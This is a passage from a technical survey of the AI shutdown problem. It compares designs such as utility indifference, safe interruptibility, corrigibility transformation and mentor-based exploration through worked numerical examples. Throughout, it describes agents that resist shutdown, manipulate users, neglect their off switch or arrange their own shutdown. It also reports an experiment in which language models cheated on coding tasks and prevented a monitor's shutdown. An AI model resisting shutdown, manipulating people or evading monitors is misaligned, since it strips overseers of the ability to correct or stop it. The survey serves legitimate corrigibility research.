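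Alexander concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody could correct. The earlier numbers can be used to illustrate why this matters. Suppose the agent will achieve 100 if its learning goes well but do 1,000 units of damage if it settles on a badly wrong goal, while people would achieve 70 without it. If the designers put the chance of a wrong goal at 1 percent, they expect 89 from letting the agent continue, so they have no reason to mind if it refuses to shut down. At 5 percent they expect only 45 and would want to shut it down. The two options are equally good at about 2.7 percent. If the wrong goal results from an error that the agent's prior leaves out, the agent gives that error no weight and refuses at either 1 or 5 percent.

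Christiano thinks the hard part is designing a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data, and he considers Yudkowsky's objection a good argument that researchers must still do this even if agents are uncertain about their goals. Optimism is still possible if agents remain far from having all the evidence. As Christiano understands Russell's view, cognitive science may keep up with AI well enough to supply a good prior for the agents that exist at the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap.

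Freedman and Gleave argue instead that approximate obedience may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The disobedient robots in their examples usually wait for more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. In the 100-round game, the robot ignores the order to shut down but never takes action a. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating obedience as a matter of degree and studying how much harm approximately obedient agents could still do.

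How reassuring this is depends on how the agent learns. A robot that learns by asking can stay on and do nothing until it gets an answer. The agent in the running example learns by running the machine, which is what the overseer wants to stop. If the machine is bad, the agent does 10 units of harm by disobeying before it learns anything. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, as in Russell's example of a robot blocking a railway line.

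### When an assistance-game agent stops as it should

Carey and Tom Everitt give conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will shut down whenever it should. In their model, set out in *Human Control*, the agent first does something that may influence the human. The human then either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent decides whether to stop. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it stops whenever the human's information implies that going on would be worse than stopping. An assistance-game agent meets this standard if four conditions hold:

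- By the time it decides, the agent has learned the human's values with certainty.
- Its decision settles whether it stops, so no other agent that it has created carries on.
- The human never requests shutdown when going on would be better.
- The agent knows everything the human has observed, apart from the human's values, which the first condition covers.

The proof relies on the agent predicting what the human would request, which the first and last conditions make possible. By the third condition, a request for shutdown means that continuing would be no better than stopping. The agent wants what is best for the human, so it chooses to stop, and the second condition ensures that it does.

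Under these conditions, the agent knows everything the human knows, so the human's knowledge is redundant in Garber and colleagues' sense and the conditions don't give the agent a reason to defer. The agent stops because it can tell that it should, and it would stop without a request. The first condition also assumes success at what Christiano considers the hard part, and an agent that is certain of the wrong values doesn't meet that condition.

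Carey and Everitt contrast this with an agent that reliably follows instructions. Such an agent must stop whenever the human requests it, make sure the human requests shutdown whenever it is needed, and avoid becoming so indispensable that stopping it would do harm. They prove that, under four conditions, a shutdown-aligned agent must come close to this by obeying every request it actually receives and keeping the human vigilant. The conditions are that the agent doesn't always shut down, that its decision determines whether it stops, that stopping does no harm on average, and that in every situation it might face, it can't rule out that shutdown is better. The last condition is hard to combine with those for an assistance-game agent, which require the agent to know the human's values and everything the human has seen.

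An agent can be shutdown aligned without obeying anyone. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It therefore stops exactly when the user would have wanted it to. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy would be worth −1, while shutting down would be worth 0. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that, in general, neither benefiting people nor accepting correction guarantees the other.

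Another example shows how an agent can go wrong by relying on its own reading of what people tell it. A person prefers one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and reports which. The agent can manipulate the person, which it believes will shift the report up by one, with 2 becoming 0. It expects to do slightly better by manipulating the person and then correcting for the shift. If it is right about the shift, this policy is worth a little more than 2/3. If manipulation doesn't change the report, the correction leads the agent to the wrong action, and the policy is worth −2/3. An agent that leaves the person alone and does what they say gets 2/3 in both cases.

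## When harm is permanent or the stop is temporary

The agent in the running example can stop a bad machine after one period, but it can never reverse a shutdown. Much of its reluctance to stop comes from that difference. It has less reason to refuse a shutdown if a bad machine does damage that continues after it stops, or if the overseer wants the machine off only for a while.

### Quasi-option value

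Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied choices that nobody can undo, such as developing wild land before anyone knows what it is worth undeveloped. If better information is coming, a planner should hesitate more than the average costs and benefits suggest. The prospect of learning adds to the value of preservation, and economists call this added value quasi-option value.

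Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a version with two periods. The planner can preserve or develop the land in each period, but development in the first is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner finds out what preserved and developed land are worth from then on. Call these values P and D. The quasi-option value is

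E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The first term is the value a planner who has preserved the land expects from choosing after the news, and the second is the value expected from choosing without it. As in Good's theorem, an average of maximums is never smaller than a maximum of averages, so quasi-option value is never negative. This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

Suppose development earns 2 in the first period and then either 10 or −8, with equal probability, while preserved land earns 0 throughout. Developing at once is worth 2 + 1 = 3 on average. A planner who ignores the chance to learn values waiting at 1, the average from developing in the second period, and so develops at once. A planner who expects to learn will develop later only if it earns 10, so waiting is worth 5. The quasi-option value is 5 − 1 = 4, which is enough to reverse the decision. *Information and the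 concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In this example, information raises the planner's best average total from 3 to 5, so its value is 2.

In the example, running the machine keeps the agent's options open and shutdown closes them. The quasi-option value of running is the 8.1 that the agent expects from the later periods, since an agent that had learned nothing would stop and get 0. Subtracting the expected first-period loss of 0.1 gives the earlier figure of 8. Traeger (2014) draws the same distinction in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, between the value of learning if one preserves the option and the net value of preserving it.

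The comparison with wild land fails because the two decision-makers get their information differently. Fisher's planner learns as time passes and so can learn while leaving the land alone, but the agent learns only by running the machine. The choice that keeps the agent's options open therefore also risks harm. Caution can be irreversible too, as it is when the agent accepts a permanent shutdown. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as its benefits, for instance when the policy requires equipment with only one use.

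### Harm that outlasts the machine

Suppose a bad machine keeps doing 10 units of harm per period even after the agent stops it, as a chemical might after leaking into groundwater. With a discount factor of 0.9, running a bad machine for just one period then causes a total discounted loss of 100. The trial is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as running the machine forever, so the agent accepts shutdown.

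For other beliefs and discount factors, the trial is worth

[p − (1 − p)L]/(1 − g).

The discount factor affects the size of this value but not its sign. The agent accepts shutdown when the odds that the machine is good are at most L, which is 10 here. When the harm ended with the machine, the threshold was L(1 − g). Patience no longer makes the agent harder to stop, because by the time it learns that the machine is bad, stopping the machine prevents none of the harm.

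Permanent harm also makes the agent more willing to accept an order that may be mistaken. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99, it starts at odds of 99 to 1, and the overseer always stops bad machines. The agent accepts an order if the error rate is at most 10/99, or about 10 percent. If the harm ended with the machine, the limit would be about 0.1 percent.

Much damage fades gradually. If the harm shrinks to a fraction d of its previous size in each period after the machine stops, the total loss from a bad trial is L/(1 − gd), and the threshold becomes L(1 − g)/(1 − gd). With L = 10 and a discount factor g of 0.9, the threshold is 1.8 if the harm halves every period and 5.3 if it falls by a tenth. The agent in the running example, at odds of 9 to 1, accepts shutdown only if the harm fades by less than about 1.2 percent per period.

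Even if the harm is fully permanent, the agent may still refuse shutdown if it can start small. Suppose it can run the machine for one period at a fraction s of full scale, which does a fraction s of the harm or good and still reveals which kind of machine it is. The trial is then worth 8.1 − 9.1s. At a tenth of full scale this is about 7.2, so the agent refuses shutdown again. It accepts only if the smallest informative trial is more than 89 percent of full scale.

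Choices that come in degrees also complicate the economic theory. Hanemann found that some of the results change when a planner can develop just part of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning should make people keep more options open if information is worth more to them the more flexible they are, but not if they are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

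### A pause instead of a shutdown

Suppose the overseer pauses the machine, finds out whether it is good, and restarts it only if it is. Like the "wait" reply discussed earlier, a pause rules out only one course of action. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.9 chance that the machine is good and worth 10, a one-period pause is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and a two-period pause is worth 7.29. The table compares these values with those of the agent's other choices at the same discount factor.

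| | Harm ends with the machine | Harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Run, and stop if bad | 8 | −1 |
| Pause for one period | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Pause for two periods | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Pause for ten periods | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The one-period pause is worth exactly the quasi-option value of running, because it gives the agent the same information at the same time without the expected loss of 0.1. If the harm is permanent, the agent prefers a pause of any length to both running and shutdown.

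If the harm ends when the machine does, the agent prefers a pause to running only if the pause is short. A more patient agent will accept hardly any more delay, because it also has more to gain from a good machine. With a discount factor of 0.99, running is worth 89, a one-period pause is worth 89.1, and a two-period pause is worth 88.2. Each period of delay gives up an expected reward of about 0.9, and the inspection avoids an expected loss of 1, so the longest acceptable pause is about 1.1 periods at either discount factor. A less confident agent will wait longer. At even odds and a discount factor of 0.99, it prefers a pause of up to ten periods to running.

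The quality of the inspection and the chance of a restart matter too. Let r be the probability that a good machine restarts after the pause, and m the probability that a bad one does. If the agent can stop a bad machine after one more period, a one-period pause is worth 0.9(9r − m). This is at least 8 when

9(1 − r) + m ≤ 1/9.

When restarting takes one period, the agent will defer to an overseer who never restarts bad machines only if the overseer restarts at least 98.8 percent of good ones. An overseer who restarts every good machine can also restart up to 11 percent of bad ones. Without the delay, an overseer who never restarts bad machines could leave up to 11 percent of good ones off, compared with 1.2 percent with it.

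If an overseer pauses the machine without inspecting it, the agent gains nothing from the delay. It faces the same choice one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Fisher makes the same point about investors, for whom the option to postpone has value only if they learn by waiting.

Even when the agent would rather run, it has much less reason to resist a pause than a shutdown. Avoiding a two-period pause with a perfect inspection is worth 0.71 to it, while avoiding shutdown is worth 8.

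The option to pause can also make shutdown orders more credible. Suppose an overseer who can only order shutdown stops every bad machine and 10 percent of good ones. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 refuses, because it accepts shutdown only if the error rate, the share of good machines shut down, is at most 1.1 percent. If the overseer can also order a pause, and pauses nine in ten of the good machines it would otherwise have shut down, the error rate falls to 1 percent and the agent accepts. This works only if the overseer still shuts down nearly all the bad machines at once. If it paused half of them too, the odds that a machine ordered to shut down is good would be 0.18, above the agent's threshold of 0.1.

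### Learning when some mistakes are irreversible

A learner with nobody to ask cannot always avoid permanent mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions and two possible environments. In the first environment, one action earns a reward of 1 every period, and the other leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no method does well in both.

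Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, or by judging it only on what it does afterwards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even the second standard is dangerous. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, in any computable environment. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation.

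The proof assumes that the agent can't get near-maximal rewards forever. For any sequence of actions, there is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which trying that sequence once more leads to maximal rewards from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to keep trying every sequence. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

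An agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior need not explore in this way. In another example from the paper, a safe action always earns 1/2. A second action earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but with probability 1/2 it never earns anything. On a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, trying the second action at the start is worth about 0.59. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Stopping protects it from some traps, but it may never find the better action, as in the cases of incomplete learning described earlier.

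#### Agents with an adviser

Kosoy lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser. The setting has finitely many states and actions, and the agent starts with finitely many hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its belief in each, and follows the best plan for it. It takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it still considers implies that the adviser might take that action, and otherwise it delegates. Because the adviser only has to choose well occasionally, the agent can end up doing better than the adviser.

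Shutting down a good machine would itself be a trap in this model, because it ends all later rewards. So an overseer who orders shutdown by mistake, even rarely, doesn't meet Kosoy's condition for an adviser.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, as BoMAI does, but also pursues rewards beyond the current episode. They assume its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that it starts with finite uncertainty. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed about 6.7 percent of its steps to the mentor and did better than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. The guarantee covers only safe exploration, so Mentee could still cause a disaster by acting on a mistaken belief.

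Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a prior over environments. Each period's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that period, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of periods is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent has to guess because it keeps meeting situations that it learned nothing about from its earlier questions.

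Their positive result requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that advice carry over between similar situations. The agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy when a situation resembles one it has asked about, and otherwise asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect which situations they face later. Here the agent must earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster. It never observes its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has no reason to run a machine just to see what happens.

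In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent wary of anything new. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, a novel situation offers it little gain and risks a large loss. If the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random to explore. They prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own plan never triggers an event with a short description before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L.

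The table shows how the proven limits on lost reward and on requests for help grow, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. T is the number of periods, H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − g), and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| | Compared with | Limit on total shortfall | Limit on help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The best policy from the start | H^(3/4) | H^(1/4) |
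| Cohen and colleagues | The mentor, from the agent's current position | No rate, but the shortfall per period approaches 0 | No rate, but the chance of asking approaches 0 |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The mentor from the start | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The best mentor, from the agent's current position | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

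When mistakes are permanent, it matters where the comparison between agent and mentor starts. If it starts after the agent has ruined its prospects, the agent can match a mentor placed in the same ruined position. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore need their separate safety result, while the early mistake counts in full under the guarantees from Kosoy and the 2025 paper.

All these agents need help in a shrinking share of periods, but the share can stay large for a long time. Ignoring constants, the 2025 limit allows requests in about 3 percent of a million periods if describing a situation takes one dimension, and in over half if it takes ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule for random exploration could give mentors up to about 35 percent of the first million steps and about 5 percent of the first billion. Kosoy's limit grows much more slowly with the horizon but rises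 steeply with the number of hypotheses.

The 2025 method also assumes a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might create a successor without the same safeguard. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor from causing harm.

### Misjudging what is permanent

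The agent may not know whether a bad machine's harm can be undone. Suppose it assigns probability q to the harm being permanent. At a discount factor of 0.9, a full-scale trial is worth 8 − 9q, so the agent accepts shutdown only if q is at least 89 percent. But it prefers a two-period pause to running once q exceeds about 8 percent.

If the agent is wrongly certain that the harm is reversible, it runs the machine expecting 8 when the true expected value is −1. If it is wrongly certain that the harm is permanent, it accepts shutdown and gives up an expected 8. A one-period pause with a reliable inspection is worth 8.1 in either case, so neither mistake matters if the overseer offers such a pause.

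A designer could instead make the agent assume the worst about whether permanent traps exist. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such an agent with ordinary Bayesian ones. In risky worlds, the cautious agent did as well as the Bayesian agents or better, without needing a correct probability of risk. In mostly safe worlds, it lost substantially more reward than they did. Assuming the worst therefore makes an agent that might do permanent harm easier to stop, but it also makes the agent give up more good machines.

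Other work tries to check reversibility before the agent acts. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) studies actions with several possible outcomes. For each outcome, it distinguishes a plan that can undo it if things go well from one that is guaranteed to undo it, and checks whether the guaranteed plan stays within a budget even in the worst case. If not, the agent can refer the decision to a human. The check's reliability depends on how accurately the agent models the effects of its actions.

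Physical measurements can correct some of the agent's errors. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a controller that allows an irreversible action only if measurements confirm that its preconditions hold. A planner's mistaken belief that it has finished a task can't trigger such an action by itself. The guarantee assumes accurate measurements and covers only the actions the controller treats as irreversible, so it would not help if the agent's designers had wrongly listed a permanent harm as reversible.

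The agent may also doubt that a pause is temporary. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-period pause that becomes permanent with probability s is worth 8.1(1 − s), and the agent prefers to run once s exceeds 1.2 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold falls to about 0.1 percent. But a chance that the harm is permanent can make the agent accept a riskier pause. If that chance is 10 percent and the discount factor is 0.9, running is worth 7.1, and the agent accepts the pause as long as s is below about 12 percent.

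An overseer could reassure the agent by having the machine restart automatically unless an inspection finds a fault. Suppose 5 percent of inspections are never finished. When the harm is reversible, a one-period pause is worth about 7.7 if the machine stays off after an unfinished inspection, and the agent would rather run. An automatic restart raises that value to about 8.06, so the agent accepts the pause. When the harm is permanent, the automatic restart lowers the value from 7.70 to 7.65, because a mistaken restart loses 100 instead of 10. In that case the agent prefers pausing to running with or without the automatic restart, so the overseer can leave the machine off until someone finishes the inspection.

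## Designs that remove learning from the shutdown decision

An agent that accepts shutdown only because it expects to do better may refuse once its beliefs, planning horizon or sources of information change. Several designs try to make shutdown independent of what the agent could still learn. Some add reward to make up for the learning the agent would miss, some keep interruptions from affecting how it learns, and some give obedience priority over any benefit from learning.

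### Paying the agent what it expected

Utility indifference, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an agent that is shut down the utility it expected from continuing. This utility is added only in the agent's utility function, so the overseer doesn't have to provide anything. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the idea as the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility.

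A fixed reward for shutdown does not work. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will give something up to make a button press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will give something up to make a press more likely. When the reward is too high, an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that someone else presses it.

In the running example, a shutdown payment of 8 equals the value of running the machine now. After one period, the agent learns whether the machine is good, and worth 10, or bad, and worth 0 because the agent would stop it. If the payment stayed at 8, the agent would resist shutdown with a good machine and seek it with a bad one. Even before the trial, it would prefer to run the machine, because running it with the 8 still available afterwards is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8) = 8.72. (The retirement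 payoff that defines the Gittins index also stays available in this way.) To keep the agent indifferent once it learns the machine's type, the payment must change from 8 to 10 for a good machine or 0 for a bad one.

Soares and colleagues build this adjustment into a model in which the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Let U_N be its ordinary utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutdown. If a press follows action a, the agent gets U_S + f(a), where

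f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown. The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not the press comes, so it will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press. It still shuts down when the press comes, because f does not depend on its final action. The agent still values learning, but it receives that value either way. Problems with more steps need a separate correction for every possible history.

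The compensation depends on what an unpressed button reveals about the machine. If a press carries no information, the compensation is 8. If the overseer stops every bad machine, an unpressed button shows that the machine is good, and the compensation rises to 10. The agent plans as if nobody will press the button, which gives it a reason to do what Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". In their example, a coin pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 to the agent, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent considers only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and in those cases the coin has landed heads.

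In the running example, a free, perfect inspection is worth 9 to the agent if it reads the result. An indifferent agent would rather wire the inspection to its own off switch so that a bad result shuts it down, an arrangement it values at 10. This does no harm here, since a bad machine ought to stop. But the same reasoning also gives the agent reason to take wild gambles, arranging its own shutdown after every outcome except the best, and to stop its overseers from shutting it down after news it considers good.

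An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working, either. Suppose maintaining the switch reduces ordinary reward by 0.01. If the switch fails, shutdown will go badly and E[U_S | press] will fall, perhaps enormously. But f subtracts that term, so the compensation rises by the same amount and the agent loses nothing. It therefore skips the maintenance and keeps the 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent prefers any such gain in ordinary reward, however small, to any improvement in how shutdown goes. An indifferent agent writing control software for heavy machinery would make no effort to ensure that the machines halt on command.

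Arbital traces this failure to the recalculation. If the agent does not anticipate that its correction will change, it will disapprove of the correction its later self uses. If it does anticipate the changes, it behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function. A comment on the page objects more broadly that corrigibility was supposed to follow from a kind of intellectual humility, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking that humility.

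### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions from experience, without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, and the robot gets 0. Carrying boxes therefore seems to yield only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

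Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. A learning method is safely interruptible if the policy it learns approaches the best policy for a world with no further interruptions, regardless of what triggers the interruptions and what the agent must do during them. Constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring, so it has to ignore some of them at first and obey a share that rises towards 100 percent. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one very general agent is safely interruptible under a schedule in which it still ignores about 7 percent of interruptions after a million steps.

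Q-learning, a standard method, has the property already. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward r and reaches state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + g × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

A similar method called Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + g × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. If an interruption forces a poor action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the action that led to it. Q-learning does not, because it uses the value of the best action available in s′, even when the agent was prevented from taking it.

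Orseau and Armstrong show how interruptions can bias Sarsa in an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in a state where nobody interrupts it and earn 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. It can also move to a state that pays 1 per step, for a total of 2 without interruptions, but interruptions there force it to take an action that pays nothing. If the agent is interrupted there at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it. A small change fixes this. After an interruption, Sarsa updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced on it.

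In the running example, a Q-learner would still value the trial at 8 no matter how often its overseer had interrupted it. But the proof requires the agent to visit every state and try every action infinitely often, so it covers repeated pauses but not a permanent shutdown, which ends the visits.

Arbital objects that these methods are interruptible because they can't represent an interruption. A Q-learner, for example, can't learn to expect one. An agent that understood its situation could work out that shutdown would end its learning, even if nobody had ever interrupted it. The same limitation prevents useful preparation. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent facing a scheduled stop at 2 a.m. every night should get its work ready beforehand, and that making it do so may require a completely different solution.

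### Paying for the plan in advance

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lets the agent understand shutdown but changes when it is paid. The method starts from an ordinary goal and gives the agent a free option to reject any order or correction. It then predicts, for each action, the total reward the original goal would yield if the agent took that action and rejected all updates. Call this prediction Q(s, a, reject). The new reward for choosing a is

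Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a, reject) if it does not,

where δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and its discount factor is 0.

In the running example, running the machine while rejecting orders is worth 8 and stopping is worth 0. The new goal therefore gives a reward of 8 + δ for running the machine while accepting orders. The agent starts the machine, and if an order arrives, it stops and loses nothing because it already has its reward. Like the myopic agents described earlier, it considers only its one-step reward, but that reward includes the value of everything it would have learned.

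The agent can reject orders freely so that the predictions don't include evasion. If it could avoid orders only by making a detour to disable the channel that carries them, the detour would serve the original goal, and the new reward would therefore favour it too. When rejecting is free, the detour only takes extra time, so the original goal gives the agent no reason to make it.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it were guaranteed to keep its goal through every authorised update. The transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal places no value on the agent keeping it. If the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has, it also achieves the original goal as well as an untransformed agent would until the first update request. Hudson proves that no other corrigible goal does better when updates never take effect.

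In a gridworld where the agent had to pass a tile that might trigger shutdown, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour. Ordinary training, extra rewards for updates and a hard-coded rule to accept them almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the prompt offered a way to prevent the shutdown, the models took it in 73 percent of runs under the ordinary goal and 1 percent under the transformed one. They cheated in about nine runs out of ten under both goals, so the transformed goal did not stop the cheating itself. The experiment changed only the prompt, and Hudson expects training to instil the goal more firmly.

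The new reward doesn't discourage actions that block updates at no loss to the agent, so Hudson wants designers to ensure that interfering with the channel always loses the agent something. The problem of the neglected switch also returns, because the prediction is made as if the agent rejects all updates, and 0.01 spent on maintaining the switch therefore counts as a pure loss. An extension penalises the agent for creating other agents that lack the property, but it requires a list of the actions that would create such agents.

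### Comparing only lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's patience theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two options. Thornley's proposal drops that assumption, so that the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, by Thornley and four colleagues, argues that these preferences can make an agent useful and that such an agent might not resist shutdown. The paper notes that economists and philosophers consider incomplete preferences common in people and sometimes appropriate.

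Having no preference differs from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between a short life and a long one will choose the long one if the long one's value rises by 1, whereas an agent with no preference between them will still have none. Good news about the value of staying on therefore doesn't make the second agent prefer the long life, and nobody has to recalculate a reward to offset the news.

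Suppose the agent in the running example faces a 50 percent chance of immediate shutdown and can give up 0.5 to remove it. An ordinary agent would gain 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 3.5 by doing so. An agent that compares only lives of equal length declines, because a long life is worth 7.5 if it gives up the 0.5 and 8 if it doesn't. Learning still matters to this agent within a life of a given length. If it has ten periods, it will try the machine in the first and use the result in the other nine.

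Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent treats surviving a shutdown order as certain even when it is very unlikely. Suppose an order has one chance in a thousand of failing. When the agent compares outcomes in which it keeps running for a long time, it assumes the order fails, so it may prepare for the work it would do afterwards even if that makes its shutdown less orderly.

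### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach leaves the value of learning in the agent's utility function but ranks obedience above it. A fixed bonus for obeying would fail with a patient enough agent. In the running example, the agent expects 8 from continuing at a discount factor of 0.9 and 89 at 0.99, so a bonus of 50 is enough only in the first case. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that obeying a shutdown instruction must be infinitely more valuable than evading it, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evasion. The agent should also prefer shutdown only when the human has asked for it, or the agent would try to shut down unasked.

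In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi works with finite weights instead. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In order of weight, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and suppose that task payoffs lie between −B and B and that any irreversible step gets the full penalty of 1. Nayebi's theorem for a single decision requires

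α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅.

An agent that maximises the sum then always waits for approval when it can, leaves the switch alone and sends only true messages. In the running example, the machine's whole future is worth between −10 and 10, so B is 10 and weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, a good machine is worth 100 and the first four weights must be about ten times as large.

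Extending the result to many rounds is much harder, because large scores later could outweigh a small gain in obedience now. Nayebi's theorem for that case doubles the margins in the first two inequalities, leaves the third as it is, and requires all three figures to exceed 2g/(1 − g) times the highest possible score for a round. For all three figures to exceed a given amount, the four safety weights must add up to more than five times that amount. Larger weights don't help because they also raise the highest possible score, so the condition can hold only if 10g/(1 − g) is less than 1, which means the discount factor g must be below 1/11. The agent in the running example accepts shutdown at any discount factor up to 0.1 without special weights, so the theorem doesn't cover the patient agents that made the problem hard.

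Nayebi's paper also bounds the probability of failure when the agent has learned its five scores imperfectly, but the bound grows more than elevenfold with each round. The paper reports no experiment. Strict priority of the kind Benavoli and colleagues propose avoids the arithmetic, but Soares and colleagues foresaw that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

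### Letting the agent learn when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a layer that learns when to involve a human. In each period, the agent chooses to act or ask, and the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

Overman and Bayati's main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one situation. They assume that the game has a shared potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value when only that player changes policy. The human's value is this potential plus a remainder that depends on the agent's policy. They also assume that the remainder doesn't fall when the agent asks less. If the agent gains by switching to acting, the potential rises, so the human's value can't fall.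 But the remainder could fall if the human would have learned something useful from being asked.

The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalises questions, oversight and unsafe actions. It includes nothing for success at the task, so it gives no value to what the agent could learn by running a machine. Suppose running a bad machine counts as an unsafe action, and the penalties are 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, as in their gridworld experiment. The agent in the running example, which thinks its machine is bad with probability 0.1, would ask to avoid an expected penalty of 5.

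They also show that if each correction loses at most ε in task performance compared with the original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − g). This bound is useful for shutdown only when shutdown is nearly the best choice. In the running example, shutdown loses 8, so the bound is 80, even though only 8 can be lost.

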